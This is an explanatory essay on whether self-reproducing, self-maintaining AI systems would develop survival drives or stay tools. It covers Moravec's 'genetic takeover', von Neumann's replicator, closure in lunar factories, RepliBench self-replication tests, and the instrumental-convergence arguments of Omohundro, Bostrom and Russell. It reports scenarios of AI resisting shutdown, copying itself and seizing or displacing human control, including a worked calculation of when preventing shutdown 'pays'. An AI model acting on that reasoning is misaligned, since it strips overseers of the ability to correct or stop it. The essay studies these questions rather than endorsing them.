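# Would self-maintaining, self-reproducing AI systems be built to survive, or stay passive tools?

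## The question and the terms it depends on

A machine is self-maintaining if it can repair itself and secure its own energy and parts without human work. It is self-reproducing if it can make working copies of itself, as software alone or as hardware and software together. Roboticists, computer scientists and philosophers have argued for decades about how machines with both abilities would behave. Some expect such machines to act to preserve themselves, while others expect them to remain tools that people use, alter and scrap as they please. Another worry is that even machines that make no effort to survive might displace people, if people find them useful enough to make in very large numbers.

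The idea of machines that copy themselves and evolve is older than the computer, as Taylor and Dorin show in their history of it. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the clearest early statement of the question in *Mind Children* (1988).

### Moravec's genetic takeover

Moravec predicted that machines would eventually know enough to handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". When that happens, he wrote, "the new genetic takeover will be complete". Human culture, which has so far depended on human bodies, would then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next.

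He took the phrase from a theory about the origin of life. In a 1982 book (listed beside Moravec's work in Tyler's *Memetic Takeover*), the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clays. A growing clay crystal can repeat the defects in its own structure. Some patterns of defects happened to catalyse organic molecules that benefited the clay, for instance by coating and protecting it, and clays with those patterns spread. Over time the molecules became more complex, until they could copy themselves without any clay and replaced it. In Moravec's version, machines replace people as the organic molecules replaced the clay. The subtitle of Moravec's *Human Culture* (1989) uses the phrase again and describes the takeover as already underway.

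In the analogy, the molecules began as something useful to the clay and ended up not needing it, but no molecule tried to get rid of the clay. In the takeover passage, Moravec likewise describes what the machines will be able to do and does not say whether they would try to preserve themselves.

Ten years earlier, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) had argued that the intentions of intelligent machines would hardly matter: "Regardless of how benevolent these machines are made, homo sapiens will simply be outclassed." He supposed that machines as clever as people would appear within about ten years and would cost as much as a pocket calculator fifteen years after that. The dates were badly wrong, but the argument does not depend on them. Such machines would cost far less than people to produce and keep, so a society could put more of them to work with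 the same resources. They would not tire, and they could work on the sea floor or in open space, where keeping a human alive is very expensive. They could also work as engineers on their own successors.

Moravec held that evolutionary pressure acts on societies and economies much as it does on organisms, and that whichever can sustain the fastest expansion will eventually dominate. In space, a community of machines could double in size much faster than one that has to build pressurised habitats for people. Communities of people and machines would come first, but the people would become a "parasitic drag", and the communities with more machines per person would outgrow the rest. He thought the ratio of people to machines would approach zero in the long run.

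The arithmetic behind this is compound growth. A community that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. Suppose two communities start at equal size, and one doubles every ten years and the other every twenty (these figures are illustrative; Moravec gives none). After two hundred years the faster one has doubled twenty times and the slower one ten times, so the slower one makes up about a thousandth of the total. This happens without either community attacking the other or any machine needing to care whether it survives.

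But the slower community has also grown a thousandfold. Only its share has shrunk, and the ratio of people to machines can approach zero even when there are more people than ever, living well. A shrinking share means a loss of power only if the machines, or whoever commands them, no longer answer to the people. Moravec also assumes that no community could stop another from adding machines. His other essay of that year, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), hints at a different picture. It calls robot factories that build more robots on the Moon a "fast growing and lucrative investment", which implies an investor who can decide to stop.

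### Tame on Earth, wild in space

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) describes a future in which people stay in control, at least locally. He puts the machines in two places and expects them to behave very differently in each.

In Moravec's scenario, automated companies on Earth do all the essential work, and people live on the taxes. The companies pay those taxes out of what human customers choose to spend, so a company that fails to please them goes out of business. Only humans vote. Each company's software would also have the law built into it. Powerful reasoning modules would make plans, and much simpler modules would score the possible outcomes as good or bad, using something like the whole body of corporate law. Moravec thought that this could produce companies "happy to die to ensure their legality". He saw little difficulty in keeping very clever machines in bondage, because an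 engineer can build a robot that enjoys the role, whereas enslaving people takes force and constant vigilance to overcome their inherited needs. His natural precedents are the worker castes of social insects. He also proposed clauses that would oblige law-abiding companies to help suppress the occasional rogue.

The outcome is different in space. Companies move their research divisions out into the solar system to escape heavy taxes on large and dangerous plants and to run enormous experiments. Some of the parent firms then fail. Moravec calls their surviving divisions "Exes", a word he also uses for people who have given up their legal standing as humans and left. The Exes have no customers and pay no taxes. Their inbuilt laws rarely apply to the situations they meet, and matter less and less as the Exes redesign themselves with no human voters to direct the changes. An Ex that falls behind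 its neighbours "is likely to be eaten". Exes can plan ahead and redesign themselves in leaps that no animal species could make, but their foresight is limited, so "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter".

He did not expect this to make Exes monstrous, because a reputation for decency is very valuable in a society of near-immortals with perfect memories. He also expected Exes to keep much of the corporate law they started with, though out of self-interest.

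So Moravec gives both answers, and which one applies depends on whether people decide which machines persist. An orphaned division leaves Earth with the same internal laws as its parent, so the machine's design doesn't explain the difference. On Earth, customers and voters decide. This is breeder selection, in which people determine which systems get copied and by what criteria. In space there is only blind selection, in which nobody chooses and whatever persists and copies itself becomes common.

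The border between the two is not very secure, even in Moravec's account. The taxes that help keep the companies tame also push them off the planet, and he suggests extending the police clauses into a planetary defence against what may come back. The tame companies are not entirely passive either. As they compete for customers, they build ever better models of human psychology, and he expects them to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers".

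Two years earlier, he had been less confident that tameness would last anywhere. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that the "perfect slaves" would make more and more decisions on their own and so "slowly develop a volition and purposes of their own", while becoming indispensable. He attributes this change to growing competence alone, without appealing to selection or distance from Earth. He doesn't explain how making more decisions would lead a robot to want something, and his 1993 design, which has separate modules for planning and scoring, gives reason to doubt that this would happen automatically.

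### Three ways to come by a survival drive

In *Transition*, a lecture he gave at the TransVision conference in Berlin and revised until 2016, Hans-Georg Michna (2001) considered whether intelligence brings a drive with it. He observed that a computer of the year 2000 does nothing until somebody gives it an instruction, and goes idle when it has finished. Judged by its behaviour alone, it has "the instinct of a perfect slave", plus perhaps a very slight tendency to look after itself. Michna argued that instinct and intelligence are independent. An instinct is a preprogrammed pattern of reactions, whereas intelligence means having a model of the world and being able to plan with it, and an engineer could in theory build either without the other. A machine of superhuman intelligence with no instinct except obedience is therefore conceivable. In his view, once machines can replicate, spread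 and improve themselves, the remaining questions are whether they would want to and whether people could prevent it.

Michna doubted that the perfect slave could last, for two reasons. First, he thought a life form with no drive at all would be inactive and would probably erode away. That is true of something left to itself, but not of a machine that people maintain. Second, he thought somebody would eventually put in a will to expand, on purpose or by accident. This prediction about people is harder to dismiss, because a single careless builder might be enough to fulfill it.

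Together, his lecture and Moravec's essays contain examples of three quite different things called a survival drive. In the broad sense, the term means a disposition to act so as to keep existing or operating.

A designer can give a machine a tendency to preserve itself. Moravec describes a robot whose program offers several alternatives at each step, each with a numerical weight. When the robot detects something good, such as well-charged batteries, a "pleasure" system raises the weights of the alternatives it has just used. After enough repetitions, the robot tends to do whatever leaves it charged. Few people would call this a will to live, but it keeps the robot running. The designer can also decide how much priority self-preservation gets. Isaac Asimov's fictional Third Law of Robotics, which Michna quotes, requires a robot to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with obeying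 people or keeping them from harm.

A machine can also adopt survival as a means to another goal. Michna imagines a highly intelligent being whose only drive is to expand. It has no instinct of self-defence, but it defends itself because it can work out that damage would slow its expansion. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would converge on means of this kind. A machine can also copy itself as a means to a goal. A robot ordered to work for the benefit of humankind might reason that if one robot serves people well, a million would serve them better.

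Selection can produce a drive without a designer or any reasoning. Michna gives the example of two life forms, A and B, of which only A spreads. Later, A will exist in many places, and B at most where it began. Similarly, after enough time, most of the machines that still exist will be of kinds that behave in ways that keep them in existence. Michna leaves out the possibility that somebody carries B to other places.

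A robot heading to its charger looks the same in all three cases, but different things would stop the behaviour in each. A designer can leave out a built-in drive. That would not stop a machine from reasoning its way to self-protection, but such a machine has a motive to survive only while survival serves its goal, so the motive ends when the job is done. Selection can produce a drive only in a population of machines that differ from one another and last or multiply at different rates, so a single machine cannot acquire one this way, however clever it is.

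### Seizure and displacement

Loss of control also takes more than one form. One is seizure, in which machines act to take control from people. Michna quotes the British cyberneticist Kevin Warwick, who predicted that once people switch on a powerful machine with something like human intelligence, they will most likely get no chance to switch it off. In his scenario, the machine dominates because it is cleverer than people.

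He also quotes the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, while saying that he does not endorse it in general. Kaczynski thought that people would drift into relying on machines for decisions too complex for any human to make, until "turning them off would amount to suicide". He explicitly set aside the ideas that people would hand over power voluntarily or that machines would seize it. His scenario is one of displacement, in which people lose their role and influence though no machine tries to take them. Unlike in Warwick's case, people could still switch the machines off, but they would depend on them too much to do so.

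A system may have a drive or lack one, and people may keep or lose control of it. The writers above give an example of each of the four combinations.

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines have a survival drive** | The companies on Earth in Moravec, which work to stay solvent but accept dissolution | Seizure: Warwick's machine that nobody gets to switch off |
| **Machines have no survival drive** | The "perfect slave" computer in Michna | Displacement: Kaczynski's drift into dependence; the communities in Moravec, if people's shrinking share costs them their say |

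Moravec's companies on Earth, the top left case, compete hard to stay in business. They are therefore not passive tools in the strict sense, meaning machines that take no steps of their own to avoid being stopped, changed or scrapped. If they are safe, it is because they rank the law above their own survival.

Whether such machines would have a survival drive and whether people would keep control of them are separate questions, and an argument about one doesn't settle the other. Proving that the machines would be passive would rule out the top row but leave displacement as likely as before. Nor would proof of a drive show that it must overcome the law or the off switch. The questions are still connected, because a machine that resists correction makes every other mistake harder to undo.

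Both also assume that the machines can physically keep going without people. Moravec's Exes grow from a small "seed" colony that lives off the material and energy of an asteroid. If the colony still needed one kind of chip from Earth, the supplier could refuse to send it. How free the machines are therefore depends on their closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a self-reproducing system can supply.

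## What it takes for machines to maintain and copy themselves, and how far they have got

A machine can copy itself without wanting to or understanding what it is doing. The mathematician John von Neumann showed this in the 1940s and 1950s, when he worked out which parts a self-reproducing machine needs and the order in which they must act. His machines existed only on paper, and he assumed their components were already available. Real ones would need ore, power, chips and spare parts, and people still do much of the work of supplying these.

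### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Many people have thought that machine reproduction is impossible in principle. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, lists the usual arguments. One is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. For example, an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars can make an assembly line. Another is that a machine needs a description of itself to copy itself, which leads to an infinite regress. The description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

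Von Neumann avoided the regress by using a single description in two ways. His scheme has four parts. A constructor reads a machine's description and builds that machine from components. A copier duplicates a description without interpreting it. A controller runs the constructor and copier in the right order. The fourth part is a description of the other three, stored on something like a tape, that doesn't include the tape itself.

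Reproduction then takes four steps:

1. The controller starts the constructor, which reads the tape as instructions and builds a second constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller starts the copier, which treats the same tape as a string of marks and duplicates it.
3. The controller puts the duplicate tape into the new machine.
4. The controller switches the new machine on and lets it go.

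Call the three working parts A, B and C, and their description D. The constructor builds a new A + B + C from D, and the copier makes a second D. The result is A + B + C + D, a copy of the original machine. The copier doesn't need a description of D, so nobody has to write one.

Living cells do much the same thing. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins, and it also copies the DNA, without reading it, to pass on to its offspring. Von Neumann published an outline of his scheme in 1951, two years before Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA.

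In the most concrete version of the scheme, the machine floats in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one specified on the tape, and throws it back if it isn't. When it finds the right part, it looks for the next and joins the two. Freitas and Gilbreath remark that it does this "without really understanding what it is doing". No step requires a motive. A virus doesn't even have machinery for building anything, and reproduces only because a cell follows the instructions it carries.

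If an error gets into the tape, the constructor builds an altered machine and the copier duplicates the altered tape, so every later descendant has the change, as long as the altered machine still works. Damage to a machine's arm, by contrast, isn't passed on. These machines can therefore vary and pass on their variations unless a designer adds checks to prevent it. Von Neumann left largely open whether such a line of machines would improve. Freitas and Gilbreath add that a constructor might build any number of "sterile" machines without much consequence, but that a single machine able to copy itself could start an "explosive" process. They expected self-copying machines to drive out those that can't reproduce.

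Von Neumann described the floating machine only informally. To get a proof, he followed a suggestion from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and restated the problem on an infinite grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. On this grid he designed a computer, a memory and an arm that could build any pattern of inactive squares, including a copy of the whole machine. The design showed that it is logically possible for machines to reproduce.

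His grid machine can reproduce but can hardly maintain itself, so the two abilities are separate. It has no general way to find out what state a square is in, so it can't examine and repair a damaged machine. Later designs by the computer scientist Richard Laing let one machine examine another part by part, which would help with repair and also make a stored description unnecessary. Unlike a physical machine, the grid machine also can't run out of materials.

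### Closure and the lunar factory

Von Neumann saw that reproduction becomes trivially easy if the parts supplied are complicated enough. The NASA team's example was a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished. In a sense the first robot has reproduced, but somebody else did almost all the work. Closure is therefore what matters in practice, and the NASA team considered it at length.

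The team tried to design a factory for the Moon that would come close to full closure. Rockets would land a 100-tonne "seed", which would grow using lunar soil and sunlight. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how it would work. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry it to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements. A fabrication section turns these into parts, tools and electronics, and an assembly section builds machines from the parts. Meanwhile, five paving robots melt soil with focused sunlight and cast it into basalt slabs, so that the factory has a firm floor to expand onto. The design also includes a power plant, a central computer and a network of radio beacons. The factory grows outward in a circle until it reaches a size its designers set in advance.

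Filling the gaps in closure is laborious. If the engineers find that the seed can't make ball bearings, they add a machine that makes them. But the factory may not be able to make some of that machine's parts either, so the engineers have to check again. A strict demonstration of closure would need an inventory of every kind of screw, spring and washer in the factory, with the number required of each. The team thought complete closure was achievable in principle, though partial closure might be more practical in the near term.

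This factory is among the most complete self-reproducing systems anyone has designed on paper, and its designers meant it to be a tool. People would control it by radio and could reprogram it to make different products or different successors. It would also repair itself, which in the broadest sense counts as a built-in survival drive. But a machine can replace its own worn bearings without having any tendency to ignore an order to stop.

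Suppose a factory with partial closure can make 96% of its own mass and has to import the other 4% (the figures are illustrative). Each tonne of imports then supports 1 / 0.04 = 25 tonnes of new factory. More generally, if the factory makes a share c of its own mass, each tonne of imports supports 1 / (1 − c) tonnes of new factory, which is 10 tonnes at 90% closure and 100 tonnes at 99%.

If the factory weighs 100 tonnes at the start, it needs 4 tonnes of imports to double. The tenth doubling, from 51,200 tonnes to 102,400, needs 2,048 tonnes of imports, so the supplier has to expand as fast as the factory does. If the imports stop, the factory stops growing, even if it still has plenty of ore and sunlight.

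If a supplier withheld parts, the machines already built would keep running until a part that only the supplier can provide wore out. Shutting the factory down this way may therefore take years, but its growth would stop once its stock of those parts ran out.

Mass can also be a poor measure of dependence. Computer chips weigh very little, so a factory that made everything except its chips might have a closure of well over 99% by mass and still be unable to build a working robot without imported chips.

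Later planners start from partial closure. In *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), the first equipment on the Moon can't fully reproduce itself, and people on Earth operate it remotely. Over about 20 years it becomes more autonomous and makes more of its own parts, until it needs nothing from Earth. The plan requires landing as little as 12 tonnes. By the end, the industry grows to 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots in the smallest version, and to as much as 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots in a more ambitious one. These figures come from simple modelling, and nobody has built the first stage yet.

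### Copying software

Programs that copy themselves have existed for a long time. Freitas and Zachary could already cite examples in many programming languages, along with simple physical machines that replicated in very specialised surroundings. For a modern AI system, the equivalent of von Neumann's tape is a file of weights, the numbers produced by training. The file is easy to copy, but running the copy also requires a computer with powerful enough chips, suitable software, electricity, and usually a paid account.

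In terms of closure, an AI system can supply its own information but none of its own matter or energy. It resembles the machine in the sea of parts, because the world is full of finished computers. Software can therefore spread very fast until it runs out of hardware it can access. After that, the number of copies can grow only as fast as chip factories, power stations and data centres allow.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, created a set of tests called RepliBench (2025) to measure how close models are to copying themselves without human help. It breaks the task into obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping the copy running. The best models of early 2025 could do many of the component tasks but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies robust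 enough to last. Across the institute's self-replication evaluations, success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

This is fast progress, but the researchers ran the tests in controlled environments, and a real attempt would have to get through every stage in turn. If there were four independent stages and a model passed each 60% of the time, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Its chances would be higher if it could retry after a failure and lower if a security team was looking for it. The researchers also told the models to copy themselves, so the tests don't show whether a model would ever try to unprompted.

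### Robots that help to make robots

Physical machines are much further from reproducing themselves than software is, even though robots are already common. Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. The standard definition of an industrial robot is a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes, which in practice usually means an arm bolted to the floor. Manufacturers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics (IFR, 2026).

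Humanoid robots could in principle take over a much wider range of human jobs, but few exist and they do little useful work so far. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. The federation counted only about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional use, as the Bulgarian outlet Таралеж reports in *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*. Research laboratories and marketing departments buy many of the rest. Some of those 7,000 only collected training data for AI models, and carmakers trying out humanoids typically use fewer than ten.

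Robots have helped to make other robots for decades. In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant in which robots would build robots "virtually without human intervention". Freitas and Zachary recount that it still planned to employ 100 supervisory staff, and 200 once output had roughly quadrupled. That was less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary factory with the same output. A Japanese government study in the 1970s had described a factory that could reproduce itself, with a crew of ten instead of about 750 workers.

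Neither plan would have enabled a robot factory to make much of what it needs to maintain and copy itself. Robots may do most of the machining and assembly, but the factory's steel, motors, chips and electricity come from outside. People still mine and refine the metals, run the chip plants, maintain the power grid, build new factories and repair the robots, with much help from machines at each stage.

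Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require factories with about 110 million square feet of floor area, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take around 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. That is only one operating worker for every 80 to 250 robots made each year, but the plants would still need people, and the estimates leave out everyone who works for the suppliers.

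Components are a tighter limit at first. Every major joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a set of precision gears that turns the fast, weak spin of a motor into slow, strong movement. Existing suppliers could equip about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry got any reducers. Denain and Rivière expect this limit to rise because reducers are easier to make than chips, which need clean rooms and tolerances of nanometres rather than micrometres. Their estimate of 500,000 assumes fairly simple hands. A robot like Tesla's current design, which has around 50 actuators in each hand, could need three times as many reducers or more.

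### How fast a robot economy could double

At 9% growth a year, the stock of industrial robots doubles about every eight years. Annual production of humanoids has lately been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière warn against relying on this trend, since going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. They look instead at past cases where demand suddenly jumped. American fighter plane output grew by a quarter each year before the Second World War mobilisation, then nearly tripled each year. With government funding, the United States built up its synthetic rubber production from almost nothing in four years. If demand for robots jumped similarly at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

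Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out most of the effect of robots building robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, tries to calculate that effect across the whole economy. He assumes that someone has developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work people can do at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots, and then asks how quickly an economy without human workers could reproduce its own physical capital.

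Binder's answer comes from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Making steel takes ore, coal and electricity, making machinery takes steel, and opening a mine takes machinery. He adds figures for the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He also replaces the workers with robots and computers, which other industries in the table must build. Then he looks for the mix of industries that expands fastest if the economy reinvests all its output.

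The standard equation for this, which also goes back to von Neumann, is x = Ax + (g + δ)Kx. The vector x lists the output of every industry, A gives the inputs each industry uses up per unit of output, K gives the capital each needs per unit of output, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out (in the simplest version, the same rate for everything). Total output has to cover the inputs used up, the replacement of worn-out capital, and enough new capital for everything to grow at the rate g. The maximum growth rate is the value of g at which some workable mix of industries satisfies the equation.

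*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder's more technical series, gives a central estimate of 0.788 a year for the growth rate g, assuming factories run about as hard as they would in an emergency. An economy growing at that rate doubles in about ten and a half months (ln 2 / 0.788 = 0.88 years). If robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories run no harder than they do today, the doubling time rises to just over two years.

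Binder supposes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 and does work worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The economy would take longer than that to double, even if robots were free, because robots need machines to work with, buildings to work in and power to run on, and all of these take longer to pay for themselves. With present technology, energy production is the slowest.

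In the calculation, construction delays and poorer ores slow growth only moderately. Mining makes up about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without much effect on the total. Oil is the exception, because building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining reserves. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double at today's costs.

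The estimates so far describe quite different things, so it helps to set them side by side.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of industrial robots | About 8 years | Growth in 2025, from IFR |
| Yearly output of humanoids | 6 months | Trend for 2022–2025, from a tiny base, in Denain and Rivière |
| Yearly output of established robot types after a jump in demand | 10–16 months | Comparison with past mobilisations by Denain and Rivière |
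| Fully automated economy that reinvests everything | About 1 year | Model by Binder |
| Fully automated economy that reinvests half | 20 months | Same model |
| Today's economy, first doubling after AGI arrives | Several years | Same model |

The last row is there because today's economy makes the wrong mix of products for fast growth. It makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools and hardly any autonomous robots. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years and the second to take two.

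His result is in line with other estimates that start from full automation, including one in *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), an analysis from the research organisation Forethought. The analysis also uses living things to set an upper bound on how quickly anything could reproduce. A reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible rate, so how fast organisms double would be better used as a lower bound on what engineers might achieve.

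These estimates agree partly because they share the assumption that matters most, full closure. Binder stipulates that the automated sector needs no human labour and nothing from the rest of the economy. His reproducing unit is a whole industrial economy of about 400 industries, rather than a 100-tonne factory. That makes the assumption more reasonable in one way, since a modern economy already makes nearly everything it needs, apart from the people. But because the calculation assumes the people have been replaced, it can't show that anyone will succeed in replacing them. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. Binder accepts something close to this. He writes that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting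 that full automation won't happen, and that this "may be right". He doesn't think present systems are close to AGI, and reports that he has tried to automate his own job and failed.

Readers of the technical series challenged Binder most on chips. One argued that cutting-edge chips are very complex to make and have long lead times, and that spending more money might not speed up production enough. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital the economy would need, and that manufacturers can make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He conceded that he hadn't investigated this in detail and that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside one of his larger sectors. This is a weakness of the method, because an input-output table records how much an industry spends on electronics, but not whether a particular machine comes from a single supplier that can build only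 a limited number each year. As with closure by mass, an item that makes up a small share of the total can still hold up everything else.

How much computing it takes to replace a worker is also very uncertain. Binder uses an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, so his test of tenfold higher costs doesn't reach the pessimistic end. He agrees that growth could slow considerably if AI workers needed a thousand times more computing than he assumes, though he expects the cost to fall quickly.

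Demand limits growth only if the machines' owners have no use for more machines. This is the answer to other economists and readers who wonder who would buy all the output.

Binder also argues that if machines could do only 19 of every 20 tasks, people could all move to the remaining ones, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The closure formula gives the same limit, 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. But a factory on the Moon can order more imports each year, while the number of people stays roughly fixed. An economy that doubled every year would therefore reach the limit in a little over four years, and would then have to automate the last tasks or slow down. It might well slow down sooner, because a former shop assistant can't quickly become a chip engineer. Binder thinks somebody would have automated the last tasks by then. Until somebody does, the people who do them can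 stop the machines from multiplying by refusing to work.

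## The view that machines will protect themselves, by design or as a means to other goals

A machine can't run unattended for long unless it can maintain and protect itself to some degree. A factory on the Moon would have to detect faults, replace broken parts, keep its batteries charged and stop its vehicles from driving into pits. Engineers therefore build some self-protection into such machines. Many writers on AI also argue that a capable enough machine would protect itself even if nobody had planned it, because it could do almost any job better by staying in operation.

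### Self-protection that engineers build in

In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots in Bristol that recharged themselves, though nothing in their circuits represented their survival. Each "tortoise" had a light sensor, a touch sensor and a two-valve circuit, and steered towards moderate light and away from very bright light. Its hutch contained a charger and a bright lamp, so a tortoise with a full battery would approach and then turn away. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive, the lamp no longer repelled the tortoise, and it drove in.

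IBM had more practical aims when it launched autonomic computing in 2001, a programme named after the part of the nervous system that controls heartbeat and digestion. Administrators could no longer keep up with large computer systems by hand, so IBM wanted the systems to configure, tune, repair and defend themselves, with administrators still setting the goals.

IBM wanted self-protection to keep useful equipment running, but in 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots designed around a drive to survive. The robots would be made of soft materials full of sensors and would regulate their own internal condition, much as a body regulates its temperature, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio argued that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as an overarching goal, and that a machine with something at stake might develop an equivalent of feelings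 and cope better in unfamiliar surroundings.

A developer could do something similar with money by giving an AI agent an account, charging it for the computing it uses, and stopping it when the account is empty. This alone doesn't create a survival drive, because the agent will spend what it has and stop if nothing in its training or instructions favours staying in credit. It may behave very differently if the developer tells it to stay in credit by any means it can find.

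The same distinction applies to robots. A robot vacuum cleaner uses floor-facing sensors to turn back at the top of a staircase. Like the lunar factory's self-repair, this doesn't stop anyone from switching the robot off, because its designers programmed it to respond to only a few hazards, and being switched off isn't one of them. By contrast, a machine that plans how to keep some measure of its own condition within limits may treat a person with a screwdriver as another hazard, unless its designers have made an exception. How much this matters depends on how well the machine can plan, since a simple robot like Grey Walter's tortoise couldn't have stopped that person, whatever its goal.

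### Self-protection as a means to a goal

Steve Omohundro (2008), an AI researcher, used the example of a chess-playing robot to argue that a machine with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. He wrote that without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, starts with a system that chooses whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. If the system can change its own software, it has a strong reason to improve it, since a better algorithm will help with everything it does later. Omohundro uses economics to predict what the improved system would be like. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent must behave as if it were maximising the average of some numerical score, called its utility, or it can lose resources for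 nothing. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one trip after another and never be better off. Because competitors can exploit such flaws, Omohundro concludes that a self-improving machine would look for its own flaws, remove them first, and become a consistent maximiser.

A robot that values only chess can't play once somebody turns it off, so any action that lets this happen has very low utility for it. Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands this.

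Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website, argues that a chess-playing robot would have a reason to stop people from unplugging it. This is a response to the common objection that people can always unplug the robot. If the robot expected a roboticist to keep trying, it would have a reason to kill that roboticist, because a utility function about chess gives murder no negative weight.

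The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom combined two ideas. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something the agent values for its own sake. The second, instrumental convergence, is that some means help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom argued that any agent with a goal that reaches some way into the future has a reason to preserve itself, since it can usually do more towards the goal if it still exists.

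Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. Most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so. Omohundro didn't think the drives were inevitable, since he defined them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Bostrom also noted that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, since little is lost by switching it off if another copy with the same goal will continue the work. He therefore considered preserving the goal more fundamental than survival. A self-reproducing system might not resist when people shut down individual computers and still be very hard to stop.

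In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 essay in Scientific American, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the example of a robot that fetches coffee instead of one that plays chess. He argued that the robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if it is dead. This doesn't depend on anyone building in a wish to survive, so the AI researcher Yann LeCun's objection that machines lack our instincts doesn't answer it. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes an AI steering a coffee robot across a street and keeping it away from trucks, also without needing an instinct. But the owner also wants the robot to avoid trucks, whereas the robot's task conflicts with what the owner wants when the owner tries to switch it off.

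Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects on more technical grounds that a chess program looks for good moves within a search space its programmers defined, and that its goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power will let the program look further ahead among chess positions, but it won't start looking for ways to avoid being unplugged, because those aren't chess moves.

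The objection is correct for chess programs, even extremely strong ones. But Omohundro's robot acts in the physical world and can predict what will happen to itself. The objection is weakest for a self-maintaining machine, which has to plan for its own power supply and spare parts to do its job.

### When preventing shutdown pays

Suppose an agent gains utility V from finishing a task, and there is a probability p that people will shut it down before it finishes. The agent can make sure this doesn't happen, but doing so reduces its utility by c. Its expected utility is (1 − p)V if it does nothing and V − c if it prevents the shutdown. Prevention is better when V − c > (1 − p)V, which simplifies to pV > c.

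With V = 100, p = 0.1 and c = 1, the agent's expected value is 90 if it does nothing and 99 if it prevents the shutdown, so a pure maximiser prevents it. It would do so even if the chance of shutdown were only 2%, although the formula gives no value to the agent's own existence.

But the formula assumes that nobody else will finish the job, that the attempt will work, and that the agent cares only about the task. The answer may be different if any of these assumptions is false.

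| Change to the example | Gain from preventing shutdown | Cost | Does a maximiser prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 1 | Yes |
| The task is nearly done, with only 5 of the 100 left to gain | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 1 | No |
| If people shut the agent down, a copy has a 95% chance of finishing the job | 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5 | 1 | No |
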